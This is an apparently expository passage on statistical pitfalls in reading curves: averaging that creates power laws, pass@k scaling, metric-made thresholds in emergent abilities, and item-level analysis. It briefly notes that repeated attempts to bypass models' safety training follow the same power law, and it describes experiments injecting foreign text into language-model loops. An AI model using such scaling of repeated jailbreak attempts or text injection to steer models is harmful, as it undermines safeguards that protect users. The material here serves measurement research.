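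In simulations with noise-free exponential learners, Murre and Chessa found that a power function fitted the average better than an exponential did once there were more than a few learners. They extend the argument from averages over people to averages over the items one person learns, and over the features that make up a single item. They prove that averaging is sufficient to produce a power law, but accept that other processes may produce one too.

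Some later evidence from individuals differs from the defenders' data. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* summarises a reanalysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 people practising various skills. An exponential fitted the learning of more than 80% of them better than a power function did, but averaging favoured the power function. The paper's own experiment, on short-term memory for the sense of balance, gave a similar result. The power function's error was 31% larger than the exponential's in individual fits, but the difference almost vanished in a single fit to all 921 data points. These studies concern practice and one kind of perceptual memory, so they do not refute the defenders' result for other material. The paper also cites a proposal by Sikström that one person's performance may draw on several memory traces that decay exponentially at different rates. In that case,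 even a power law measured in one person would come from a mixture of exponentials.

A sum of just two exponentials can fit data about as well as a power law. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* fits both to four data sets, including the one that Ebbinghaus, who pioneered the study of forgetting, collected on himself. On average, the power function explains 98.7% of the variance and the sum of exponentials 99.6%. After a standard penalty for the sum's extra parameters, the two are nearly level. Ebbinghaus's own data favour the power function, and another of the four data sets favours the exponentials.

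Averaging also distorts power laws. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) extends the earlier proof and finds that averaging power functions tends to give a log-power function, in which the logarithm of time replaces time. This curve keeps flattening on logarithmic axes. A perfectly straight group average on those axes is therefore weak evidence against individuals following power laws with widely different exponents.

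### Repeated attempts at the same problem

Psychologists disagreed about the shape of the forgetting curve for a single item, so they could not assume one. For repeated attempts by a language model, the curve for a single problem can be derived. If the model solves problem i with probability p_i on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p_i)^k, which falls exponentially with k. For a problem with p_i = 0.01, the chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

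*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) starts from an apparent conflict with this calculation. Earlier work had given the Pythia family of open language models 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from the MATH mathematics dataset. Averaged over problems, the negative logarithm of the success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts, k. This quantity nearly equals the failure rate when failure is rare. The exponent rose from 0.194 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 0.370 for the largest (12 billion). When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each problem separately, the same quantity fell exponentially with k on every problem.

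The plots of single problems are weak evidence that the attempts were independent. The researchers calculated each curve from the total number of successes on that problem, without using the order of the attempts, and this method gives a nearly exponential curve whether or not the attempts were independent. The sampling procedure is better evidence, since every attempt was a fresh sample from the same model, with no access to the earlier attempts.

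Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt success rates across problems, and pass@k the average chance of at least one success in k attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove two theorems about them. According to the sufficiency theorem, if the density of very hard problems behaves like a power of p near zero, the aggregate follows a power law. In symbols, for constants b > 0 and C > 0,

if f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1) as p → 0, then −log(pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b) as k → ∞

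The necessity theorem runs the other way. Under mild regularity conditions, an aggregate power law can arise only from such a density:

if −log(pass@k) ≈ A·k^(−b) as k → ∞, then f(p) ≈ (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) as p → 0

Here ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one. The first theorem also requires the error in f to shrink fast enough. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) likewise derives a power law from any distribution of difficulties whose left tail follows a power law.

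This case differs from the sigmoids of the previous section because of the necessity theorem. If attempts are independent, the aggregate exponent b identifies the left tail of the success-rate distribution, where the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b. This rules out a population of equally hard problems. It also rules out one in which every success rate exceeds some positive minimum, because failure would then eventually fall exponentially. If the fitted exponents hold in that range, the share of problems with a success rate below one in 10,000 is about 43% of the share below one in 1,000 for the largest Pythia model. For the smallest model the figure is about 64%, so more of its hard problems have success rates very close to zero.

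Data on repeated attempts to get past models' safety training fit the same account, including one case that had neither the tail nor the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also used the link between the tail and the power law to estimate exponents, by fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculating the aggregate curve from it. On synthetic data with known exponents, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes.

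The theorems describe the limit of unlimited attempts, but a real experiment stops at some number n. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, treat the problems as random draws from a large population and record only how many of the n attempts succeed on each. The chance of any given count is a polynomial of degree n in p, the problem's success probability per attempt. The counts therefore determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, but in general not the rest of the distribution of p, even with infinitely many problems. These averages determine pass@k for k up to n, but usually not pass@k for larger k or the tail exponent.

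Singh and Singh construct two populations that give exactly the same distribution of success counts over n = 64 attempts. Success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first population and take only a finite number of values in the second. The probability that k attempts all fail follows a power law, 1/(k + 1), in the first population but eventually falls exponentially in the second.

Singh and Singh show how much this can matter using real data from Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta that had made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. The recorded success rates imply a 3.1% average chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. They calculated that with only 16 attempts per problem, the counts would have been compatible with any value from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range would have shrunk to between 3.08% and 3.19%. These ranges leave out the error from having only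 128 problems, so adding more problems would not have narrowed them.

Assuming a family of distributions allows accurate extrapolation to more attempts only if the family is right. Singh and Singh fitted a Beta distribution to the counts of correct answers that 64 attempts per problem would give on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The fitted distribution predicted a failure rate after 1,000 attempts that was more than 85 times lower than the lowest rate consistent with the full records.

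For the Pythia models, 10,000 attempts are enough to estimate success rates well down to roughly one in 10,000, and the power law describes the tail over that range. It cannot continue forever on a fixed set of 128 problems. With enough attempts, the hardest solvable problem would account for most of the remaining failures among solvable problems, and the failure rate among them would then fall exponentially.

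The exponent also doesn't show why the hard problems are hard. A success rate of one in 1,000 may reflect a single insight that the model rarely has, or three independent steps that each succeed one time in ten. Both give the same item curve. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the tail exists, neither of which concerns how a model solves problems. Benchmark designers deliberately include problems with a range of difficulties, and researchers may be more likely to notice and report data sets that show an interesting power law.

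### Learning curves and the frequency of situations

The mixture may also lie in the material that a learner encounters. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, models learning as a series of encounters with situations, where situation k turns up with probability p_k. In the simplest version, the learner masters a situation the first time it appears and never forgets it. Each situation therefore goes from unmastered to mastered in a single step. After D examples, the chance that the next situation is still unmastered is

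x(D) = Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)^D

Each term is an exponential in D, and rare situations have the slowest ones. If K situations are equally common, all the rates are equal and x(D) is approximately e^(−D/K). If the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, with p_k proportional to k^(−(1+β)), Novikov shows that x(D) falls as a power law with exponent β/(1 + β). For β = 1 the exponent is one half. The same learner then has two very different curves:

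| Examples seen | Unmastered, 1,000 equally common situations | Unmastered, Zipf frequencies with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

Novikov describes two more mechanisms. The first is averaging over learners with gamma-distributed learning rates, which gives a power law, as in the forgetting dispute. The second is training a single network by gradient descent, the usual method, which changes the network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. In a quadratic approximation, the error splits into independent components that shrink exponentially, each at a rate set by the curvature of the error in one direction. If the initial error is spread over these rates according to a gamma distribution, the total error falls as a power law in the number of steps.

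All three mechanisms rely on the mathematics of the first example, with situations, learners or directions in parameter space as the items. They can produce the same shape with the same exponent. Novikov adds that even a power law and an exponential differ noticeably only at late times and over a wide range of measurements, so data can hardly separate the mechanisms in practice. He concludes that a learning curve does not reveal the structure of the learning system, which follows from his examples because several structures produce the same curve.

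He also makes a stronger claim, that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the environment and only secondarily the learner. His argument for non-identifiability counts against reading curves this way, because if differences between learners or between directions in parameter space can produce the same power law, observing that power law does not show that the environment was responsible. The stronger claim would need evidence about what varies in a given case.

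His own model also contains a counterexample. In one version, all situations are equally common, but the chance of mastering a new one can depend on how much the learner already knows. If that chance stays constant, the curve is exponential, and if it grows in proportion to what the learner knows, the curve is logistic. If it falls as a power of the unmastered share, the curve is a power law. With suitable constants, this last case is the slowing process dx/dt = −0.05x³ from the start of this section. The environment is the same in all three cases, so the differences in shape come only from the learner.

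The claim therefore holds for learners that master each situation independently and with a constant chance. Novikov considers it empirically testable, and notes that machine learning lets researchers vary the environment of a learner whose structure is known. Researchers could train the same network on the same situations, once with Zipf frequencies and once with equal ones. If the power law still appeared with equal frequencies, unequal frequencies could not be its only cause.

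The result would be harder to interpret for a network that generalises. Novikov states that his model treats each situation as either mastered or not, and so leaves out transfer of skills, interference between skills, and generalisation, which he calls an essential part of what machine learning studies. Suppose the situations are addition problems, some common and most very rare. A learner that memorises answers must see each problem before it can solve it, so the shape of its curve will depend on how often each problem appears. A learner that acquires a few general rules, each useful in many common problems, will soon solve the rare ones as well, and its curve may be exponential. What counts as a separate situation therefore depends on the learner, and for the second learner the frequencies of individual problems would be the wrong ones to put into the formula.

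## Sharp thresholds and the choice of metric

A scoring rule can turn gradual change into a threshold. Exact match, for instance, gives a model credit only if every token of its answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the exact-match score is p^L. For a 20-token answer this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
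|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Raising the accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 removes two errors per answer but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 removes less than one error per answer and adds 46 points. A researcher who plotted only the exact-match scores might conclude that the model had suddenly acquired the skill.

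If exact match creates the threshold, models should pass 50% earlier on shorter versions of the same task. The score reaches 50% when p = 2^(−1/L), so models should cross it at roughly p = 0.87 for a 5-token answer, 0.966 for 20 tokens and 0.993 for 100.

The formula depends on errors being independent. At a per-token accuracy of 0.95, the exact-match score could be as high as 0.95 if all the errors fell in the same 5% of answers, or zero if every answer contained exactly one error. Researchers cannot calculate one score from the other, so they need to measure both.

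Picking the top answer also creates a threshold. As the right answer's margin over its only rival rises from −2 to 2 logits, its probability rises smoothly from 12% to 88%, but the top answer switches from wrong to right when the margin crosses zero. Average accuracy over a test set changes steeply only if the margins on many questions cross zero at nearly the same dose. A sudden rise in accuracy across thousands of varied multiple-choice questions therefore needs further explanation.

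### Sharpness depends on both axes

Suppose a model's score rises by one point for every 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training. If the compute axis is linear, the graph is a straight line. If the compute axis is logarithmic, 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP are equally spaced, but the scores at those points are 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, so the curve looks flat for most of its length and then rises steeply.

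Changing the vertical axis can also remove a threshold. The logarithm of the exact-match score is L·log p, so plotting it against log p gives a straight line with slope L. Stretching one axis unevenly can turn any continuous curve that always rises into any other curve of that kind, including a straight line. Felicio's flip rates, discussed earlier, are a milder case because they followed a straight line against one measure of distance and a square-root curve against another.

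Any continuous, strictly increasing change of either axis preserves a curve's perfectly flat stretches and true jumps, but finite data can rarely establish that a curve has either. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets a 20-token answer right about once in a million attempts, so its score on any ordinary test set would be zero. The measured curve therefore looks flat even while the true accuracy is rising.

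Some scales have a justification that doesn't depend on how the curve looks:

- **Log-probability** adds up over the tokens of an answer, even when the tokens depend on one another, because the model computes each token's probability given the tokens before it.
- **Log-odds** suit questions about how inputs combine. Independent pieces of evidence add on this scale. Layers also add their outputs to the residual stream, and apart from the final rescaling the logits are linear in that sum.
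- **Probability** suits questions about consequences, since the expected number of failures is proportional to it.
- **Plain units of dose**, such as tokens, minutes or FLOP, suit questions about cost.
- **Logarithms of dose** need evidence that equal ratios have equal effects, for example from a power law that holds over a wide range.

Steering strength is an intermediate case. Its unit is arbitrary because it depends on the length of the steering vector, but doubling the strength doubles the vector added at the steered layer. Training steps are a less natural scale, since the learning rate affects how much the network changes at each step and often varies during training.

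### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about thresholds in language models concerns model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of scale, then rose well above it. On an arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2·10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters), and Google's LaMDA models until about 10^23 FLOP (68 billion). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while some models trained with 3·10^23 to 5·10^23 FLOP did much better.

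Such thresholds matter for forecasting because they can't be predicted from smaller models' scores. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about five times the computation of the largest models that had failed. But the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. Wei and colleagues note that better data may lower it, and that fine-tuning to write out intermediate steps helped models with as few as 40 million parameters do eight-digit addition.

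Wei and colleagues themselves warned that exact match may disguise many small improvements as emergence. On six of the tasks, they measured cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the target answer, and found that it improved even among small models whose ordinary scores were near chance. They considered the metric an incomplete explanation because classification tasks, which do not involve long answers, also showed jumps. They suggested that real thresholds could arise because a problem that needs a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least about that many layers.

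A smooth fall in cross-entropy does not by itself show that the ability is growing smoothly. A model that learns to answer a multiple-choice question with one of four letters instead of starting a sentence gives the right letter a higher probability, even if it has become no better at picking the right one.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo extended the metric explanation to emergent abilities in general, arguing that they result from researchers' choice of nonlinear or discontinuous metrics, not from a fundamental change in larger models. Hong and Hong (2025) report in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that Schaeffer et al. found mostly smooth curves when they re-plotted results with continuous metrics, but accepted that some jumps might be real.

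Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by plotting performance against pre-training loss, the average cross-entropy on the training text, instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 data sets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size or amount of training. On eight data sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

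Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct choice also stayed flat until a loss of about 2.2 and then rose. The Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, improved before that point. They argue that this early improvement does not show any knowledge of the answers.

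A continuous metric can improve while the ability of interest stays flat, because the metric also rewards something else. Suppose a model always gives option A a probability of 70% and each of the other three options 10%, and each option is right equally often. Its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. If it learns to give every option 25%, the score improves to 0.75, but the average probability of the correct choice is 25% in both cases. The score improves only because the model is no longer overconfident.

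This is good evidence that right-or-wrong scoring did not create the plateau on the two exams. It doesn't extend to the mathematics problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match. Even on the exams, gains on some questions could have offset losses on others, leaving the average at 25%. Performance also climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curve bends rather than jumps, and the result does not identify what changed inside the models.

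The four data sets share a threshold, although two use multiple-choice questions and two need worked solutions. Performance on RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice questions much like MMLU's, improved from the start. Learning the format is therefore unlikely to explain the delay, and Du and colleagues suggest that the tasks with a threshold are simply harder.

The overlap between models of different sizes is a good reason to use loss as the dose, but it does not justify any particular spacing on the axis. The same points would overlap if the axis showed the square or the logarithm of the loss. The spacing matters a great deal when converting a threshold into model size. For a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues take the loss to follow

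L(N) = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L_∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. A threshold at loss η then corresponds to a model of size

N = N₀·(η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

With the made-up values L_∞ = 1.7 and α = 0.1, a threshold at a loss of 2.2 gives a predicted model size of 1,024·N₀, and a threshold at 2.1 gives about 9,500·N₀. An error of 0.1 in locating the bend on the loss axis would therefore change the predicted size about ninefold.

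### Several metrics that bend together

A single metric can create a bend, but Hong and Hong argue that several metrics bending at the same time rule this out. They trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters five times on Shakespeare's text. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, divided them into words and marked a word correct if it appeared in the training text. They then counted correct and incorrect words in consecutive windows of 21 words.

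From these counts they calculated the dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean. A Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events, has a dispersion of 1. They also calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the counts and a Poisson distribution with the same mean. Early in training, the dispersion of correct words was near 1 and that of incorrect words was well below it, and by the end the two had swapped. Both measures showed a cusp between steps 230 and 250, about when the average correct word grew from 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The usual loss curves remained smooth. Hong and Hong conclude from these independent measures together that the reorganisation is real and not an artefact of the metric.

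But the measures are not independent. If each word is correct with probability q, regardless of the words around it, the number of correct words in a 21-word window follows a binomial distribution with mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q). The dispersion is then 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 10% to 90%, the dispersion of correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, that of incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence for correct words rises from about 0.003 to about 0.7. A rising share of correct words would therefore produce the swap without any change in how the words are arranged.

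The cusps could have the same source. Hong and Hong report that the number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250. If the share of correct words dipped at that point, every measure calculated from it would change at the same time. One reported detail does not fit this explanation. The divergence for correct words stayed high while their dispersion briefly returned towards 1, yet under the binomial model both depend only on q. Clustering of correct words in some windows might explain the mismatch. Comparing the counts at each checkpoint with a binomial distribution that has the same q would test for clustering, whereas the Poisson comparison does not separate clustering from the change in q.

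The way they generated the text could also have made the change more abrupt. By default, they always took the most likely next character (the arg-max), so a small, smooth change in the logits can replace one character with another and change all the text that follows. The loss depends on the probabilities before this choice, which would explain why it stayed smooth. The average length of correct words is less closely tied to q than the other measures, but it comes from the same generated text.

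Hong and Hong also argue that their case is stronger because the transition appears when training steps are plotted on a linear rather than a logarithmic axis. A true jump would appear on either axis, so the choice of axis adds no evidence of a jump. A steep but continuous rise could look sharp or gradual depending on the axis, and there is no special reason to treat the linear one as correct.

### One experiment with several half-effect doses

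Researchers who study longer processes must also choose an endpoint, meaning what must happen, and by when, for a run to count as changed. Kaplanski's experiments with recursive loops show how much this choice can matter, but they are reported in a single-author preprint, and the main results come from one small model, gpt-4o-mini.

In his main experiment, the model kept extending a transcript while the software kept only the latest 12,000 characters. At step 15 he injected text from a late stage of another run, chosen to resemble the loop's usual output. To compare runs, he converted the last 4,000 characters at each step into a vector and sorted the vectors into 12 clusters. He made 200 runs at each of eight doses of injected text, between 20 and 400 tokens. He then repeated the experiment, keeping the full transcript and using doses of up to 3,000 tokens.

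| What counts as a change | Latest 12,000 characters kept | Full history kept |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends in a different cluster from an undisturbed run | 50% at about 40 tokens | – |
| The run changes cluster at the injection and ends outside its original cluster | 36% at 400 tokens | 50% at about 400 tokens |
| The run changes cluster at the injection and ends in the cluster it first moved to | 16% at 400 tokens | 50% at about 1,500 tokens |

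The right dose depends on the question being asked. The limited memory dropped the injected text within 10 to 15 steps, so by the end the model was continuing a transcript that no longer contained it. The low plateaus in that version are therefore weak evidence of how well the model itself resists the text.

The estimates are also imprecise. Three methods gave estimates of 36, 41 and 52 tokens for the lowest half-effect dose, but its 95% interval is 8.5 to 242 tokens, mainly because the starting texts came from only five families. For the strictest endpoint, Kaplanski gives a range of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. He did not repeat these measurements on a second model.

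The 40-token figure also includes the stochastic floor, the rate of about 35% at which undisturbed runs disagree with each other. At 20 tokens, 41.5% of disturbed runs differed from their controls, only 7 points above the floor. At 400 tokens, 67% differed, 32 points above the floor. Kaplanski subtracts the floor and concludes that the net effect never reaches 50 points. But with this floor, almost 85% of runs would have to differ for the net effect to reach 50 points.

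Toxicologists face the same problem when some untreated animals die. They often use Abbott's formula, (R − c)/(1 − c), where R is the observed response and c is the response without treatment. It estimates the share of animals killed by the poison among those that would otherwise have survived. Applied to Kaplanski's figures, it gives an effect of 10% at 20 tokens and 49% at 400, so 400 tokens is almost a half-effect dose. The formula assumes that the dose and the background cause act independently, which may not be true here because a disturbed run can end in the same cluster as its control by chance. The method used to remove the floor can therefore determine whether the tested range includes a half-effect dose.

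The floor, meaning how often undisturbed runs differ from each other, needs to be measured in the same kind of loop as the disturbed runs. When two roles took turns in a dialogue, 5 tokens of off-topic text changed the final cluster in 62% of runs, and larger doses did not consistently raise the rate. This might mean that dialogues are extremely sensitive, or that undisturbed dialogues already differ about that often. A curve that is high at every dose fits both explanations, but comparing pairs of undisturbed dialogues could tell them apart.

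The strictest endpoint also produced a dip that depended largely on timing. With full history, the share of runs still in their first new cluster was 51% at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and 41% at 3,000. Larger doses combined text from several runs, which could have caused the dip, but it reappeared when Kaplanski repeated a single text to reach the required length. The dip shrank by about half when he recorded the new cluster three steps later, after the model had added some text of its own. When he extended the runs from 30 steps to 80, it shrank by 73% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. He designed these checks after seeing the dip, but they give good reason not to attribute it to a special mechanism at 2,000 tokens.

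A further control tested loops in which each new output replaces the whole previous text. The injection procedure itself caused most of their apparent extreme fragility, because the injected text overwrote the model's output and so became the loop's entire state. Kaplanski compared this with a version in which the model saw the injected text while producing one output, and the loop then continued from that output alone.

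| Type of loop | Changed runs when the text overwrites an output (80 and 200 tokens) | Changed runs when the model only sees the text once (80 and 200 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Add each output to the transcript | 54% and 70% | 40% and 36% |
| Paraphrase and replace | 92% and 98% | 32% and 18% |
| Summarise, negate and replace | 90% and 92% | 18% and 12% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs, so small differences mean little, but the 60 to 80 point differences in the replacement loops are much too large to be chance. They show that the experimenter's procedure can produce a nearly saturated curve even when the model is much less responsive to the text.

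Finally, the average curve conceals differences between the families of starting texts. In an earlier pilot with limited memory, Kaplanski found the following shares of changed runs:

| Starting texts | 20 tokens | 80 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | 10% | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Practical | 40% | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| Creative | 20% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Reflective | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
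| Emotional | 30% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Average | 26% | 34% | 54% | 48% |

He describes these as five different response shapes: a threshold followed by a fall, a late rise, a weak upward trend, a nearly flat line, and a curve that rises and then falls. Each family had only 10 runs at each dose, so random variation could account for much of this detail. For instance, the fall from 40% to 10% in the emotional family is a difference of three runs. The contrast between 90% and 30% at 200 tokens is harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that the families do respond differently, but establishing the shape of each curve would take many more runs.

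## Curves for single items

Kaplanski's families of starting texts responded differently, but each family's curve was still an average over its runs. Plotting each item separately can show whether a gradual aggregate curve comes from items that each change gradually or from items that jump at different doses.

Two test sets can have almost identical aggregate curves, with 12% of answers changed at dose 3, 50% at dose 5 and 88% at dose 7, while their items respond differently. In the first set, every item follows the aggregate curve. In the second, a typical item goes from 12% to 88% within half a unit of dose, and the doses at which this happens vary widely between items. Plots of twenty items from each set would show the difference, along with any items that never respond or move the wrong way.

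### Designing an item-level sweep

The experimenter needs to test the same items at every dose. If each dose uses different questions, there are no item curves to plot, and differences in difficulty between the sets can add bends to the aggregate curve. The doses also need to be close enough together to show the shape of each item's rise.

Each item also needs enough samples at each dose. If its true rate is 50%, ten samples give a standard error of 16 percentage points and a hundred give 5. For one-token answers, the experimenter can skip the sampling and compute the probability from the logits. Arg-max answers are no substitute for either method. A prompt always gets the same arg-max answer at a given dose, so it can only score 0 or 1, and every item curve will consist of steps whatever happens inside the model.

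Fitting each item separately works badly when the data are sparse. An item with no changed answers in ten runs at dose 4 and ten in ten at dose 6 has no finite best estimate of its slope. A hierarchical model handles this by estimating all the items together and assuming that their thresholds and slopes come from common distributions. A simple version is

y_i(d) ~ Binomial(n, p_i(d))

log(p_i(d)/(1 − p_i(d))) = k_i(d − θ_i)

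θ_i ~ Normal(μ, σ_θ²), k_i ~ Normal(κ, σ_k²)

Here y_i(d) is the number of changed answers in n runs of item i at dose d, and p_i(d) is the chance of a changed answer on each run. Item i has threshold θ_i and slope k_i. The thresholds have mean μ and standard deviation σ_θ, and the slopes have mean κ and standard deviation σ_k. The model pulls the estimates for poorly measured items towards the average and leaves well-measured ones nearly unchanged.

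An item's curve rises from 12% to 88% over 4/k_i units of dose, so the experimenter can compare this width with σ_θ. Both test sets above have μ = 5. The gradual items have κ = 1 and σ_θ = 0, and the steep ones have κ = 8 and σ_θ = 1.7.

The assumed distributions can also mislead. Researchers often force slopes to be positive, which would hide any item whose curve falls as the dose rises. A single bell curve for the thresholds may blur two distinct groups of items into one. Items with slopes near zero have no meaningful threshold, so it is safer to estimate their slope and their log-odds at dose zero. Plotting the raw item data next to the fitted curves helps catch these problems.

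### Abrupt learners behind smooth averages

Psychologists faced the same problem with learning curves, where the "items" are people or animals and the dose is practice. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) cites several warnings that averaging may create the smooth curve, including a 1956 paper by Estes on inference from group curves. Averaging preserves some shapes, such as straight lines, whose average is a straight line with their average slope. It does not preserve steps, because if each animal's performance jumps after a different number of trials, the average changes gradually.

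In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam looked for such jumps in data from conditioning experiments on animals including pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice. Individual animals often changed abruptly from the untrained level of responding to the trained level. Donner and Hardy call this strong evidence that individual learning curves are not smooth power laws, but add that the result may not extend beyond animal conditioning.

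*Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning* describes two human tasks whose average learning curves were nearly identical, but whose individual curves distinguished two kinds of learning. In one task, individuals performed at chance for many trials and then suddenly solved it, which suggests that they had discovered a rule. In the other, each person's accuracy improved gradually, as it would if people were memorising the stimuli one by one. A hierarchical logistic regression estimated when each person began to do better than guessing, when they solved the task, and how steep the transition was.

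A simpler method is the backward learning curve. The researcher finds the block of trials in which each person first meets a criterion, calls it block 0, and averages performance across people for each block before and after it. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies this method to simulated learners who improve suddenly at different times. Their ordinary average looks continuous, but the backward curve, with a criterion of 83% correct, shows the sudden improvement.

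Backward curves also exaggerate jumps. Block 0 must meet the criterion and the block before it usually does not, so even a noisy learner who improves slowly will show some jump there. Researchers can measure this effect by applying the same procedure to simulated gradual learners.

Donner and Hardy analysed a much larger dataset of 25,280 learning curves from 22,460 users of Lumosity, an online brain-training program. Each curve contained one person's first 500 scores on one of four tasks. A single power law fitted each task's average curve almost perfectly, with R² above 0.99. They then fitted every individual curve with up to ten power laws joined end to end, each covering at least 50 scores.

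According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, a single smooth function was the best description for only 14% to 22% of participants, depending on the task. Adding pieces to the fitted function always improves the fit, so these percentages depend on how strictly the researchers penalised extra pieces. In Donner and Hardy's tests on simulated curves, a common criterion, the AIC, wrongly split 52% of the curves that had only one piece. Their stricter method wrongly split 18% of those curves and missed the breaks in 22% of the curves that had several pieces.

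These error rates make the result more convincing. The method would have assigned about 82% of people to the single-piece group if everyone had followed one power law, and about 22% if nobody had. The reported 14% to 22% is therefore what one might expect if nobody followed a single power law, provided the simulations resembled the real data.

That condition may not hold. Donner and Hardy estimated the noise from runs of three consecutive scores and assumed that the errors were independent. If a participant slept badly for a week, the method would treat the lower scores as part of the learning curve and might add a piece to fit them. A smooth curve that was not a power law could also need more than one piece.

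The individual curves are also less step-like than those of the animals. Each piece is smooth, and after the researchers subtracted the estimated noise, a single power law explained 86% of the remaining variance, compared with 91% for joined pieces. Performance dropped immediately at 78% of the breaks, but in over 80% of cases the new piece overtook the projected old one within 50 exercises. Donner and Hardy reasonably interpret this as people switching to strategies that are better in the long run, but they did not observe anyone's strategy.

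Even a true jump in behaviour leaves the underlying process uncertain. *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)* describes how abrupt individual curves led some researchers to question associative models, in which learning accumulates in small increments. One alternative is that learners test simple rules until they find one that works. But an association could also strengthen gradually and affect behaviour only after it passes a threshold, just as an arg-max answer changes suddenly when a steadily drifting margin crosses zero.

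### Graded populations of all-or-none cells

A biological experiment shows how sharply individuals can differ from their average. The hormone progesterone causes oocytes (immature egg cells) of the frog *Xenopus* to mature. Each cell either matures or does not, and an enzyme called MAPK drives the change. Biologists wanted to know whether MAPK's own response is also all-or-none.

According to a Stanford University page on the research, the average activation of MAPK in pooled oocytes rises gradually with the dose, following a Hill curve with a coefficient of about 1. But when Ferrell and Machleder (1998) measured individual oocytes, they found a response equivalent to a Hill coefficient of at least 35, more than ten times the coefficient for oxygen binding to haemoglobin.

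Going from 10% to 90% of the maximum response requires multiplying the concentration by 81^(1/n), where n is the Hill coefficient. This is an 81-fold increase for n = 1 and an increase of about 13% for n = 35. If each cell's response is nearly a step, the pooled curve mostly describes how the cells' thresholds vary, and the middle 80% of thresholds would span an 81-fold range of concentrations.

The single-cell curves ruled out a gradual response within each cell, but they did not show where the switch was, since MAPK might have passed on an all-or-none signal from an earlier step. Locating the switch required an intervention further along the pathway. A later review by Ferrell and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers injected Mos, a protein that activates the chain of enzymes leading to MAPK. The response was still all or none, so this chain can generate a switch-like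 response itself. Ferrell and colleagues suggest positive feedback as a plausible mechanism.

### Items that move in opposite directions

Averages can also hide items that respond in opposite ways. For instance, the long plateau that Du and colleagues found on the MMLU exam could have hidden gains on some questions that cancelled losses on others. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) looked for this pattern in 56 models that are old by current standards.

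Wu and Lo sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and plotted performance against training compute. They measured performance as the negative squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, counting only the listed choices. As compute increased, performance on easy questions rose, fell, and rose again, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. The early trends roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat until performance on easy questions began its second rise. They found similar patterns, with varying strength, on five other multiple-choice tasks.

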